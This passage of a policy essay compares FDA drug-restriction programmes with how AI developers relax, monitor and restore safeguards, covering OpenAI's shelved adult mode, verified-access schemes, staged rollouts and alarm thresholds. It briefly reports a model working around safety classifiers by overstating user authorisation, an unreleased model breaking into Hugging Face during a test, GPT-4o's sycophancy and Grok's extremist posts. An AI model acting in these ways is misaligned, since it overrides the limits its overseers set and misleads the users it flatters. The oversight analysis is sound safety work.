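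In February 2025, OpenAI relaxed its written rules to permit erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, 2025). In August, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI responded by tightening its safeguards. It said it would soon send conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which it had found followed safety guidelines more consistently. On September 16, it announced parental controls and a system for predicting users' ages (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, 2025).

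Four weeks later, on October 14, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions "in most cases". He argued that they had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reports that erotica for verified adults was due around December. In an August podcast, Altman had said the company was proud to have resisted the temptation of a "sex bot avatar", according to Fortune (2025).

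Altman announced two relaxations. The general one depended on ChatGPT handling distress well. Allowing erotica also depended on telling adults from minors, but an age check cannot identify the adults whose emotional attachments worried OpenAI in 2021.

### The October mental health data

OpenAI published its evidence on October 27, about two weeks after Altman's statement. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of trouble and how much answers had improved in GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had recently reached 800 million weekly users, according to MyJoyOnline, so even tiny percentages represent many people.

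| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| The same share of 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, old and new GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

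(The figure for suicide counts explicit signs of planning or intent. Some users appear in more than one column.)

Small differences in measurement could significantly change the estimates of how many users are in trouble, as OpenAI warned. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1% from false positives alone, which is higher than the estimate for psychosis and mania.

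The evidence that the answers improved is stronger, although the clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did. The clinicians compared GPT-5 with a different older model than the tests used, and they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in undesired answers from 20% to 5% would then look like a fall from 29% to 18.5%. A 75% reduction would appear as a 36% reduction, so the clinicians' ratings are compatible with a large improvement.

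However, OpenAI did not say what share of answers in real use still fell short. A 65% fall would leave 3.5% of answers unacceptable if 10% had been unacceptable before, or 0.35% if 1% had been. It also measured ChatGPT's answers but not what happened to the people who read them.

Adler called on OpenAI to prove that it was ready to bring back erotica, and suggested regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. Adler also objected that the company had given no historical comparison. OpenAI did compare old and new answers, but it gave no earlier figures for the share of users in distress. Those figures would be useful but hard to interpret, because the share can change when different people start using ChatGPT.

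The larger problem with the adult mode is that OpenAI reported no results for erotic conversations. Better answers to someone in crisis are a reason to relax restrictions on ordinary conversation, but they provide little evidence about whether months of sexual role play would make a lonely adult more dependent. If the adults who chose erotica resembled ChatGPT's users as a whole, about 1,500 in every million would show signs of heightened attachment each week. The real number could well be higher, since people already attached to a chatbot may be the most interested. A warning screen might not help much. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted by MyJoyOnline, said that a person at mental risk may be unable to heed one.

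### Twelve million minors

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. That month it also briefed its council on well-being about the adult mode, which the members unanimously opposed. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would get around the protections, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

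Sherwood News reported from the same investigation that the age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate it would misclassify about 12 million of them. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that 5% of the misclassified minors would use erotica.

| Minors taken for adults | Minors with access | Minors using it |
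|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12 million | 600,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 5,000 |

These figures apply only if age prediction alone decides who can use the adult mode. Asking every user of that mode for identification would keep out many of the 12 million, but not teenagers using a parent's account.

Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* describes the problem as an error rate above 10%. An overall error rate would be a poor measure of an age gate. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 100 million of them are minors, a system that classed everyone as an adult would misclassify every minor but have an error rate of only about 11%. The developer should report the errors for minors and adults separately.

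Making the system stricter would admit fewer minors but misclassify more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who worried about giving up their privacy to get out. Among about 800 million adult users, each additional 1% mistaken for minors means 8 million more people must prove their age or accept the restrictions.

Age prediction is easier to test than rare harms. If a test on 3,000 minors of known age mistook none of them for adults, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.1%. But it is hard to recruit the right minors, because teenagers who join a study with their parents' consent may behave differently from those who pose as adults. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called for outside auditors, as well as OpenAI, to test the system. This would help because OpenAI had a commercial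 reason to prefer a lenient test.

### OpenAI shelves the plan

OpenAI had by then narrowed the plan to text only, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The launch slipped from December to early 2026, and in early March the company delayed it again to work on other products. In late March it put the adult mode on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, citing the Financial Times, says that investors thought the likely reward didn't justify the risk and that employees questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission. OpenAI now wanted to wait for long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment.

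The best argument for allowing erotica in ChatGPT was that it is easy to find elsewhere. Axios notes that the most popular pornography site had 3.3 billion page views in February 2026, and Elon Musk's Grok already offered sexual role play. Blocking erotica in ChatGPT may therefore do little to keep teenagers from sexual material, and may push adults towards less careful services. But OpenAI's advisers were mainly worried that users would come to depend on a companion that replies, remembers and flatters, and Grok is a better comparison for that than a pornography site. Researchers could follow new users of such companions over several months, although those users chose the product and might have become isolated anyway.

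On the published evidence, shelving the plan was reasonable. OpenAI had not shown that erotica was safe for adults in general, and its sorting of users was much too inaccurate. The company has since become better at recognising vulnerable users. In May 2026, it described "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT use context from earlier conversations when someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others. A future adult mode could use similar signals to exclude adults in distress, which an age check cannot do. OpenAI would need to test separately how many of these adults the system missed, and users would have to accept closer monitoring of very private conversations.

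### Access for verified professionals

Companies can check a user's profession more easily than their state of mind, but verified professionals often get access to far more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to Claude models, including the restricted Mythos models, with looser biology safeguards. Scientists need this access because professional biology questions still went to a weaker model even after the August changes to Fable 5's classifier. R&D World reported that in early September the programme was open only by invitation to selected US organisations, and that Anthropic had developed it with the US government. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

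Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security work, with three tiers. According to Anthropic, organisations that use its developer platform or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while subscribers to smaller plans can apply for one, called Defense Access. In a letter about the programme, Anthropic (2026) said it would continue to block ransomware development for everyone, including members, and invited members to report blocks they thought were mistaken.

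OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, now called Daybreak Access, has Blue and Red tiers. Individual applicants must pass a government ID check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. For biology, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to selected institutions with service agreements with the company, and takes their biosafety and security controls into account. Checking an institution's controls is more informative than checking names alone, because good controls make it harder for one employee to misuse the access unnoticed.

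By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is developing automated monitoring that would run on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers with an existing zero-data-retention agreement can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Some of the users with the loosest safeguards may therefore leave the fewest records, which would make a low count of misuse in that group less reassuring.

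Neither company has published results that would settle whether its programme sorts users correctly. Anthropic's Mythos page and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describe who can join, but give no figures for how many applicants the companies reject or how many members they later expel. OpenAI says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and uses them alongside its other safeguards.

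Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of whom intend harm, and the checks stop 90% of those 10 and 5% of the honest applicants. The checks then admit about 9,490 honest people and one dangerous person, and turn away about 500 honest people. That could be excellent for a tool that helps with ordinary hacking. For help with a pathogen, one dangerous person may be too many, so the other safeguards still have to be strong.

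A developer could estimate the 90% by hiring testers to submit applications with fake employers or stolen identities. If the staff rejected 30 out of 30 convincing fakes, the upper bound on the share getting through would be about 10%. The test would cost little, and the developer could repeat it whenever it changed the admission rules.

Evidence about members also goes out of date when the model changes. The Cyber Verification Program covers future models, which may be more capable. Mythos 5.2, released about two months after Mythos 5.1, scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3%. A dangerous member could do more harm with the newer model, even if the admission checks worked as well as before.

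### Certified prescribers and pharmacies

Verifying that a user is a professional is similar to certifying a doctor under a REMS, but a drug programme can also require a certified pharmacy to make its own checks. Because the pharmacy is a separate business, it can still stop the drug from reaching an unsuitable patient if the doctor is careless. The doctor also risks losing their medical licence.

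A verified AI user has fewer outside checks, because the same person decides what help is appropriate, asks for it and uses it. A classifier or monitoring system can compare each request with what the developer approved, but it should be separate from the main model. Anthropic found rare cases in its internal use where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

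The fentanyl programme shows the danger of relying only on checks at admission. Many enrolled prescribers broke its rules, and the FDA's files contained no report of any being removed for it. An AI company that checks identities carefully but never expels anyone could have the same problem without knowing it.

### Unequal access

Verification favours large, established organisations in rich countries. An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a small hospital may have nobody to fill in the application. This is unfair, and in cybersecurity it can also weaken defence, because criminals attack small organisations too.

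The companies have partly answered this objection by widening access. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, an earlier access scheme for its Mythos models, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and now lets individuals apply for some cyber access. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists. These subscriptions reduce cost, but they do not help someone who cannot pass verification.

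Unverified users may lose little in many fields. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. Unverified users lose most in areas such as professional biology, where the danger is also greatest. A fair scheme could accept other proof of competence, such as published work or a reference from a verified laboratory, and let rejected applicants appeal.

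Admitting more users to the scheme also relaxes the safeguard. A good record among 150 carefully chosen organisations does not show that 10,000 less familiar ones would be as safe, so the developer should expand in stages and test the admission checks on the new kinds of applicant.

### Privacy

Checking identities creates a store of sensitive information that someone could steal or misuse. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that OpenAI uses an outside service, Yoti, which can ask for a photograph or government ID. OpenAI says it deletes the data as soon as the check is complete. The center worries more about smaller companies. Character.AI, which runs a popular companion chatbot, says it might share users' data with advertising partners.

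Age prediction spares most adults from showing ID, but it requires analysing everyone's behaviour. The alternative is to ask for ID only from users who want the restricted feature. That would affect fewer people, but for an adult mode it would connect their identity with an interest in erotica, and a leak could be very damaging. The least intrusive arrangement would probably have an outside service confirm only that the user is over 18, without giving the chatbot company a name or learning which feature the user wants.

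Professional access justifies more intrusive checks because the potential harm is greater and fewer people apply. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens may reasonably have to identify its staff, but someone who wants to read a romantic story should have to provide much less information.

### Borrowed credentials

A perfect check at admission doesn't help if someone else later uses the account. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity programme to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, and those who don't comply go back to standard access. FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, says that a phishing email cannot steal a physical security key. Passkeys protect well against password theft, but a member can still lend the key, sell access or turn malicious.

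Developers can look for signs of such sharing, such as a sudden change in what an account is used for, or use from two distant places at once. They can also limit each member to an agreed project, which makes a borrowed account less useful. These measures are harder to apply to consumer products, because families often share devices and few people would buy a security key for access to erotica. A test of an adult mode's age gate should therefore include minors using adults' accounts, even when the adults have correctly proved their age.

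## Monitoring after the change and restoring the restriction

Testing before relaxing a safeguard always leaves some doubt, whether the change covers everyone or only verified users. The developer can learn much more once people use the looser version, but only if it keeps collecting the right data. The developer also needs to be able to restore the old restriction.

### What the FDA keeps when a programme ends

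When the FDA ends a REMS, it can still rely on the drug's label, adverse-event reports, insurance records and long-term studies. Doctors can read about the danger on the label, but the label doesn't measure anything. Manufacturers must report adverse events they learn about, while patients and doctors can do so voluntarily. These reports can reveal an unexpected kind of harm, but not how common it is. The FDA can estimate rates from insurance records through its Sentinel system, because the records also cover patients who weren't harmed. It can also require the manufacturer to follow patients after treatment to detect harms that take years to appear.

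The FDA kept most of these protections when it ended the REMS for CAR-T cell therapies in June 2025. In these therapies, a laboratory modifies a cancer patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer, and doctors infuse them back into the patient. The cells can cause a severe immune reaction or damage the nervous system, so the REMS required hospitals to have special certification and keep tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction, on site. FDA (2025) reasoned that cancer doctors now had guidelines and long experience with both reactions, and that reports of these reactions had remained stable.

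The FDA loosened the label at the same time. *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that patients previously had to stay near a treatment centre for four weeks. The new label specifies two weeks near a health care facility, with daily monitoring for at least the first week. If reports of severe reactions now rise, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible, because the earlier stable reports came from patients who had both protections.

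The boxed warning and reporting duties remain, and manufacturers must still run studies that follow patients for 15 years. Those studies are mainly meant to find new cancers and other long-term effects, whereas the REMS addressed reactions that doctors need to treat quickly. The FDA will probably have to rely on ordinary adverse-event reports to notice whether ending the REMS made those reactions more dangerous.

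### Clozapine since June 2025

There is still little evidence about what happened after the FDA ended clozapine's REMS. Rubio (2026), in *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination*, had the impression that prescribing had become easier but saw no fundamental change, and noted that good data were limited. Rubio considers payment a major remaining obstacle, because clinics can't bill for much of the extra care that clozapine patients need.

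The best available study of prescribing is ambiguous. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) used the health records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder.

| Monthly average | January 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New clozapine patients per 10,000 eligible | 9.86 | 14.99 |
| New clozapine patients | 154 | 140 |
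| Eligible patients in the records | 157,320 | 102,989 |

The rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose by about half even though the number of new patients fell, because the number of eligible patients in the records shrank faster, especially after late 2025. If the patients who remained were sicker or saw doctors more often, the rate could have risen without doctors becoming more willing to prescribe the drug. Preusch and colleagues warned about the shrinking denominator and the lack of a control group. Researchers could check the rate of new prescriptions for another antipsychotic in the same records. If it rose just as fast, the end of the REMS would probably not explain the increase.

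Much of the case for ending the programme was that more patients would get an effective drug. The study does not establish whether more patients got it, and it did not measure blood tests, neutropenia or deaths.

Doctors no longer have to send blood counts to the REMS, so the FDA has lost that source of data, although it was a poor one. The agency could repeat its Sentinel analysis, which found that 21.9% of treatment courses from 2020 onwards had no blood test in the first six months. A clear rise in that share would be a warning well before anyone could count extra deaths.

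Counting the harm itself will take longer. Sarpatwari, Mahesri and colleagues (2026) have since published the Brigham group's comparison with olanzapine in *Risk of neutropenia-related hospitalisation among clozapine initiators*. It gives a baseline of 12 hospital admissions among the new clozapine users in their first six months. The records that Preusch's team used include about 140 new users a month, so collecting a group as large as the Brigham one from them would take ten years, though a national system could do it faster.

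Researchers should also count cases among new patients separately. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* found that serious neutropenia was about 15 times less common in the third year of treatment than in the first. A rise among new patients could therefore go unnoticed in an average that includes people who have taken the drug safely for years.

### Natalizumab's withdrawal and return

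The FDA reacted quickly to a problem with natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, and then allowed it back under much tighter rules. It had approved the drug in November 2004. By then, about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it for at least a year, and nobody in the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. By the rule of three, this excluded a PML rate above about 2.7 per 1,000, but only for about a year of treatment.

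Three months later, the manufacturer suspended sales after two patients developed PML and one of them died. According to the FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*, both had taken the drug for more than two years. They were in studies that the FDA had required to continue after approval. Patients who started natalizumab after approval had taken it for about three months at most, so reports from ordinary use would probably have revealed the problem much later.

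Two cases of PML were enough to suspend sales of natalizumab because PML is extremely rare and neither patient had a known risk factor. A third case soon emerged. The manufacturer re-examined patients from the earlier trials and found no more cases. The FDA then let a trial resume in February 2006 and sales in June. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency called this a rare decision and acknowledged that the drug would cause more deaths. But the suspension had harmed patients too. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis* notes that multiple sclerosis can return to its earlier level of activity within four to seven months of stopping the drug, and sales had stopped for 15 months.

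FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* lists the conditions for the drug's return to the market. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all had to register. Patients needed a brain scan before treatment, and checks after three months, six months and every six months after that. Staff also complete a checklist before each infusion. Jones and Katz report in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients* that the manufacturer generally won't send more of the drug for a patient until it has the checklist. This gives clinics a strong reason to report, which they lack when reporting is voluntary.

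The programme counts patients as well as cases, so researchers could calculate rates and look for risk factors. Patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML have a risk below 0.1 per 1,000, according to *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics*. The risk can reach 23 per 1,000 for patients who have the antibodies, have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system and have used natalizumab for more than two years. Doctors can now treat these groups differently. Even so, *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme for not requiring doctors to report antibody results.

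Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) describes an analysis by researchers at the manufacturer and a statistics company. The US rate of PML rose from 0.27 cases per 1,000 patients in 2009 to 2.25 in 2015, then stayed about the same until 2023. These rates appear to be cumulative, because the 2023 rate equals all 246 cases divided by all 116,752 patients. A cumulative rate changes slowly and can hide an improvement. The confidence intervals imply about 10 cases by 2009 and 180 by 2015, so new cases fell from nearly 30 a year between 2009 and 2015 to about 8 a year afterwards. Better patient selection or a fall in the number of people taking the drug could explain this.

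Jones and Katz, who worked at the FDA, ended their presentation on the programme by asking "Does it really help?" There is weak evidence that it does. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* gives a worldwide PML rate of 3.96 per 1,000 in 2015, well above the American rate, but patients elsewhere may have had different risk factors or taken the drug for longer. The restrictions are still in force. In July 2026, the FDA changed the assessment timetable for a rival version of natalizumab to count PML accurately across all natalizumab products.

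### Two AI updates that failed within days

AI developers can reverse a change much faster than drug companies can, but they can also expose far more people before anyone notices a problem. OpenAI and xAI each had to undo an update in 2025.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 24–25 | OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model |
| April 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its instructions late that night |
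| April 28 | OpenAI began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| July 4 weekend | xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | An xAI code update also fed Grok some outdated instructions |
| July 8 | xAI removed the weekend's instruction and paused Grok's replies, after the code update had been live for 16 hours |

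The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI did not intend to relax a safeguard, but the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

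Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and to a small trial in which users liked the new version. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. A larger trial would not have helped, because people tend to like flattery. The sycophancy would have raised the ratings, and adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

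Grok began posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) and Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) linked this to the weekend's instruction, but xAI blamed the later code update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* explains that outdated instructions in the update led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. Those instructions also contained language about political incorrectness similar to that in the weekend's instruction, so the explanations overlap. Making two changes within days of each other made the cause harder to identify.

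The clearest signal xAI missed was in Grok's own replies on X. They were public, so reviewers could have read a sample within an hour of the code update. Automatically comparing the approved instructions with those the live system was receiving might have revealed the outdated text even sooner.

### Releasing a change in stages

A developer can limit the damage from failures like these by releasing a change to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had limited the update to 1% of them that weekend, it would have reached at most about 5 million people.

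However, a stage with few users also provides less information. If a whole service has 10 serious incidents a week, a stage covering 1% of its users will have about one every ten weeks. A doubling would go unnoticed at that stage, and even a tenfold increase would mean only one incident a week. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of conversations from the first group, since they can spot worse answers long before there are enough incidents to count.

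After the general release, the developer can keep a random 5% of accounts on the old safeguard as a comparison group. If incidents rise equally in both groups, the relaxation is probably not the cause. Keeping this group doesn't expose anybody to extra risk, unlike an experiment that loosens a safeguard for a few people.

The people in the first stage can also give early warning of slow harms, as the natalizumab trial patients did, because they will always have used the change the longest. This only works if they get the change well before everyone else and the developer keeps following them after the others have it.

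### Setting an alarm

Developers also need to decide how many incidents should cause concern. If incidents arrive independently at an average of λ a week, the chance of exactly k in a given week follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With 10 confirmed incidents expected each week, an alarm set at 18 will go off falsely in about 1.4% of weeks. If the relaxation doubles the rate to 20, the alarm will go off in about 70% of weeks. A lower threshold would catch the increase more often but cause more false alarms.

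| Alarm goes off at | False alarm in one week | At least one false alarm in a year | Doubling caught in one week | Doubling caught within three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.3% | 99% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 18 | 1.4% | 53% | 70% | 97% |
| 21 | 0.2% | 8% | 44% | 83% |

At a 1.4% chance of a false alarm each week, the developer is more likely than not to get at least one in a year of weekly checks. A company that tracks 20 kinds of incident this way should expect about 15 false alarms a year, and its staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

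Repeated checks can also make a harmful change look safe. If the developer moves to the next stage as soon as a week passes without an alarm, a change that doubles incidents has about a 65% chance of reaching the next stage within three weeks. The developer should instead decide in advance how long each stage will last and judge it on the total number of incidents.

Totals over several weeks also detect smaller increases better. If incidents rise by half, to 15 a week, the alarm at 18 goes off in only 25% of weeks. An alarm at 55 incidents over four weeks has about the same 1.4% chance of a false alarm in each four-week period, but it detects the same rise about 76% of the time. A developer could use a weekly alarm for sudden failures and a four-week one for gradual increases.

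These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but one shared jailbreak can cause a dozen in a day. If clustering doubles the variance of the weekly counts, the alarm at 18 incidents could go off falsely in about 6% of weeks instead of 1.4%. The developer should check the threshold against its own past data before relying on it.

### Delayed and unreported harm

When a developer relaxes a safeguard in stages, each stage needs to last longer than the harm takes to show, because monitoring can't detect the harm before then. Suppose a looser companion chatbot makes some users dependent on it, but the damage takes eight weeks to become visible. If the developer starts with 1% of users and doubles the share every week, everyone will have the new version by the eighth week, just as the first cases appear. Making each stage long enough may be impractical for harms that take years to show.

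Unreported incidents cause a different problem. As with the mifepristone reports, a steady count can hide a rise in harm if reviewers find a smaller share of it. This could easily happen with a classifier, because reviewers often look at the requests it blocks. When the developer loosens it, they see fewer of the harmful conversations. Limited staff time can also hide an increase. If reviewers can only confirm about 10 incidents a week, the count will stay at about 10 even if many more occur.

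A developer can estimate what share of harmful conversations its usual channels, such as user reports, miss by having people review a random sample of all conversations. If reviewers find 50 harmful conversations and the usual channels had caught 10 of them, those channels are catching about 20%. If that share falls after the safeguard is relaxed, a steady count of caught cases no longer shows that harm is steady. For very rare harms, though, random review will find too few cases to be useful.

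Monitoring may also become harder just as developers depend on it more. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become more difficult, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until a model is in use. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning could miss more if newer models solve hard problems without visible reasoning or get better at controlling what it reveals. A developer that relaxed a safeguard because it trusted such a monitor should retest the monitor with each new model and reconsider the relaxation if the monitor has become worse.

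### Putting the restriction back

A restoration trigger is a result, specified in advance, that requires the developer to restore the old restriction. Without one, the people who approved the relaxation will have to judge whether they made a mistake, often when the data is ambiguous and users like the looser version.

The right trigger for restoring the restriction depends on how often the harm would happen anyway. For PML, two cases were enough. If an AI harm is expected once every 20 weeks, the probability of two confirmed cases in a given week by chance is only about 0.1%. For more common harms, the trigger has to be a count like the one above. If the alarm at 18 restored the restriction automatically, users would lose access because of a false alarm about once every 16 months. That seems acceptable for serious harms if the developer can investigate within days. For mild harms, the developer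 could investigate before restoring the restriction.

The trigger is useful only if the developer can act on it. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's instructions within hours, but it needed about a day to return everyone to the previous version without causing new problems. A developer should rehearse restoring the safeguard and measure how long it takes. It should also keep testing the old safeguard against new jailbreaks, because a classifier that worked well may be easy to defeat six months later.

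Some drug restrictions would be much harder to restore. To bring back the clozapine REMS, the FDA would have to enrol doctors, pharmacies and patients again. It stopped enforcing the programme in 2021 because a replacement system had problems. A regulator that may need a restriction again could keep the registry running for a while after the requirement ends.

Restoring a restriction, however quickly, can't take back the answers a model has already given. A user who has received instructions for an attack can save and share them. In the earlier biology example, the looser classifier let through 8 more harmful requests a day, so if the trigger took three weeks to work, 168 more would get through first. A developer also can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after publishing them. Anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove the refusals.

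A good plan for restoring the restriction can therefore justify relaxing a safeguard on weaker evidence when each incident does limited damage, as with most scams. Such a plan adds much less to the case for relaxing a safeguard on help with pathogens, where a single answer might be enough to cause serious harm, and almost nothing to the case for publishing a model's weights.

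## Who decides and what must be published

Someone has to judge whether the tests, monitoring and plan for restoring a safeguard are good enough to justify relaxing it. The FDA makes the comparable judgment for drugs. For an AI model, the company that wants the change usually runs the tests, judges the results and chooses what to publish.

| | Drug restriction | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The manufacturer, sometimes on the FDA's orders | The developer |
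| Who advises | FDA staff and, on hard cases, outside experts in public | An internal group, sometimes with invited experts |
| Who decides | The FDA | The developer's leadership |
| What the public sees | The revised programme, plus the papers and votes from any committee meeting | Mostly what the developer chooses to release |

A developer gets the extra revenue from relaxing a safeguard but may pay for little of the harm. Under the earlier rule, a relaxation worth $1 million a year broke even at two permanent injuries a year. A company that keeps the whole benefit but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would break even at 20 injuries a year, so it could follow the rule honestly and still accept ten times too many.

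Safeguards can also be expensive to run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory after an unreleased model, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model this way because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company can therefore misjudge which safeguards it needs without being greedy, and an outsider might have questioned OpenAI's assumption about the model's abilities.

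### The FDA's outside advisers

The FDA has standing advisory committees of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists. It screens members for financial ties to the companies involved, although it can grant waivers. Before a meeting, it publishes briefing papers from its own staff and the manufacturer. Members of the public can speak at the meeting before the experts vote and explain their votes. Committees usually include a non-voting industry representative.

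The votes of FDA advisory committees are only advice. In November 2020, no member of one committee accepted the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it seven months later, and three advisers resigned. But the public could see that the agency had gone against its experts and could ask why.

The FDA also decides whether to hold a meeting and what to ask. Asking whether a restriction is "necessary" can favour removing it, as the clozapine vote showed.

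The FDA has its own conflict of interest, because fees from drug companies pay for much of its drug review. It also does not routinely publish manufacturers' REMS assessments, and the researchers who studied the fentanyl programme had to obtain the files through a freedom of information request. But the FDA is a more credible judge than the manufacturer because it does not earn more when a drug sells better.

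### Anthropic's promises before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before 2026, the policy was built on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that a model needs once it reaches certain abilities. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

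That commitment always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes how it widened. The policy's first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards.

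Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic could lower them under the exception | Anthropic keeps them whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model | Required for more capable future models | A recommendation for the industry |
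| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | An implied commitment | Anthropic may pause but does not promise to |

The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, access controls and security controls. For safeguards already in use, version 3.0 is therefore stricter than the policy it replaced. But Anthropic can keep a classifier while changing its threshold or rules. Six months later, it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. This is compatible with the promise as long as the new version still meets the standard, and Anthropic itself judges whether it does.

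The company can also change the standard. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) records that it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month. In October 2024, after completing a set of evaluations three days late, it had extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing lowers the quality of the tests.

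Both changes may have been sensible, but both made a standard easier to meet around the time Anthropic had to meet it. Outsiders can see this because the company lists every version of its policy and posts marked-up copies of many. This record resembles the table of past changes that the FDA recommends for every REMS, but it covers only the policy, not each adjustment to a classifier.

### The argument over version 3.0

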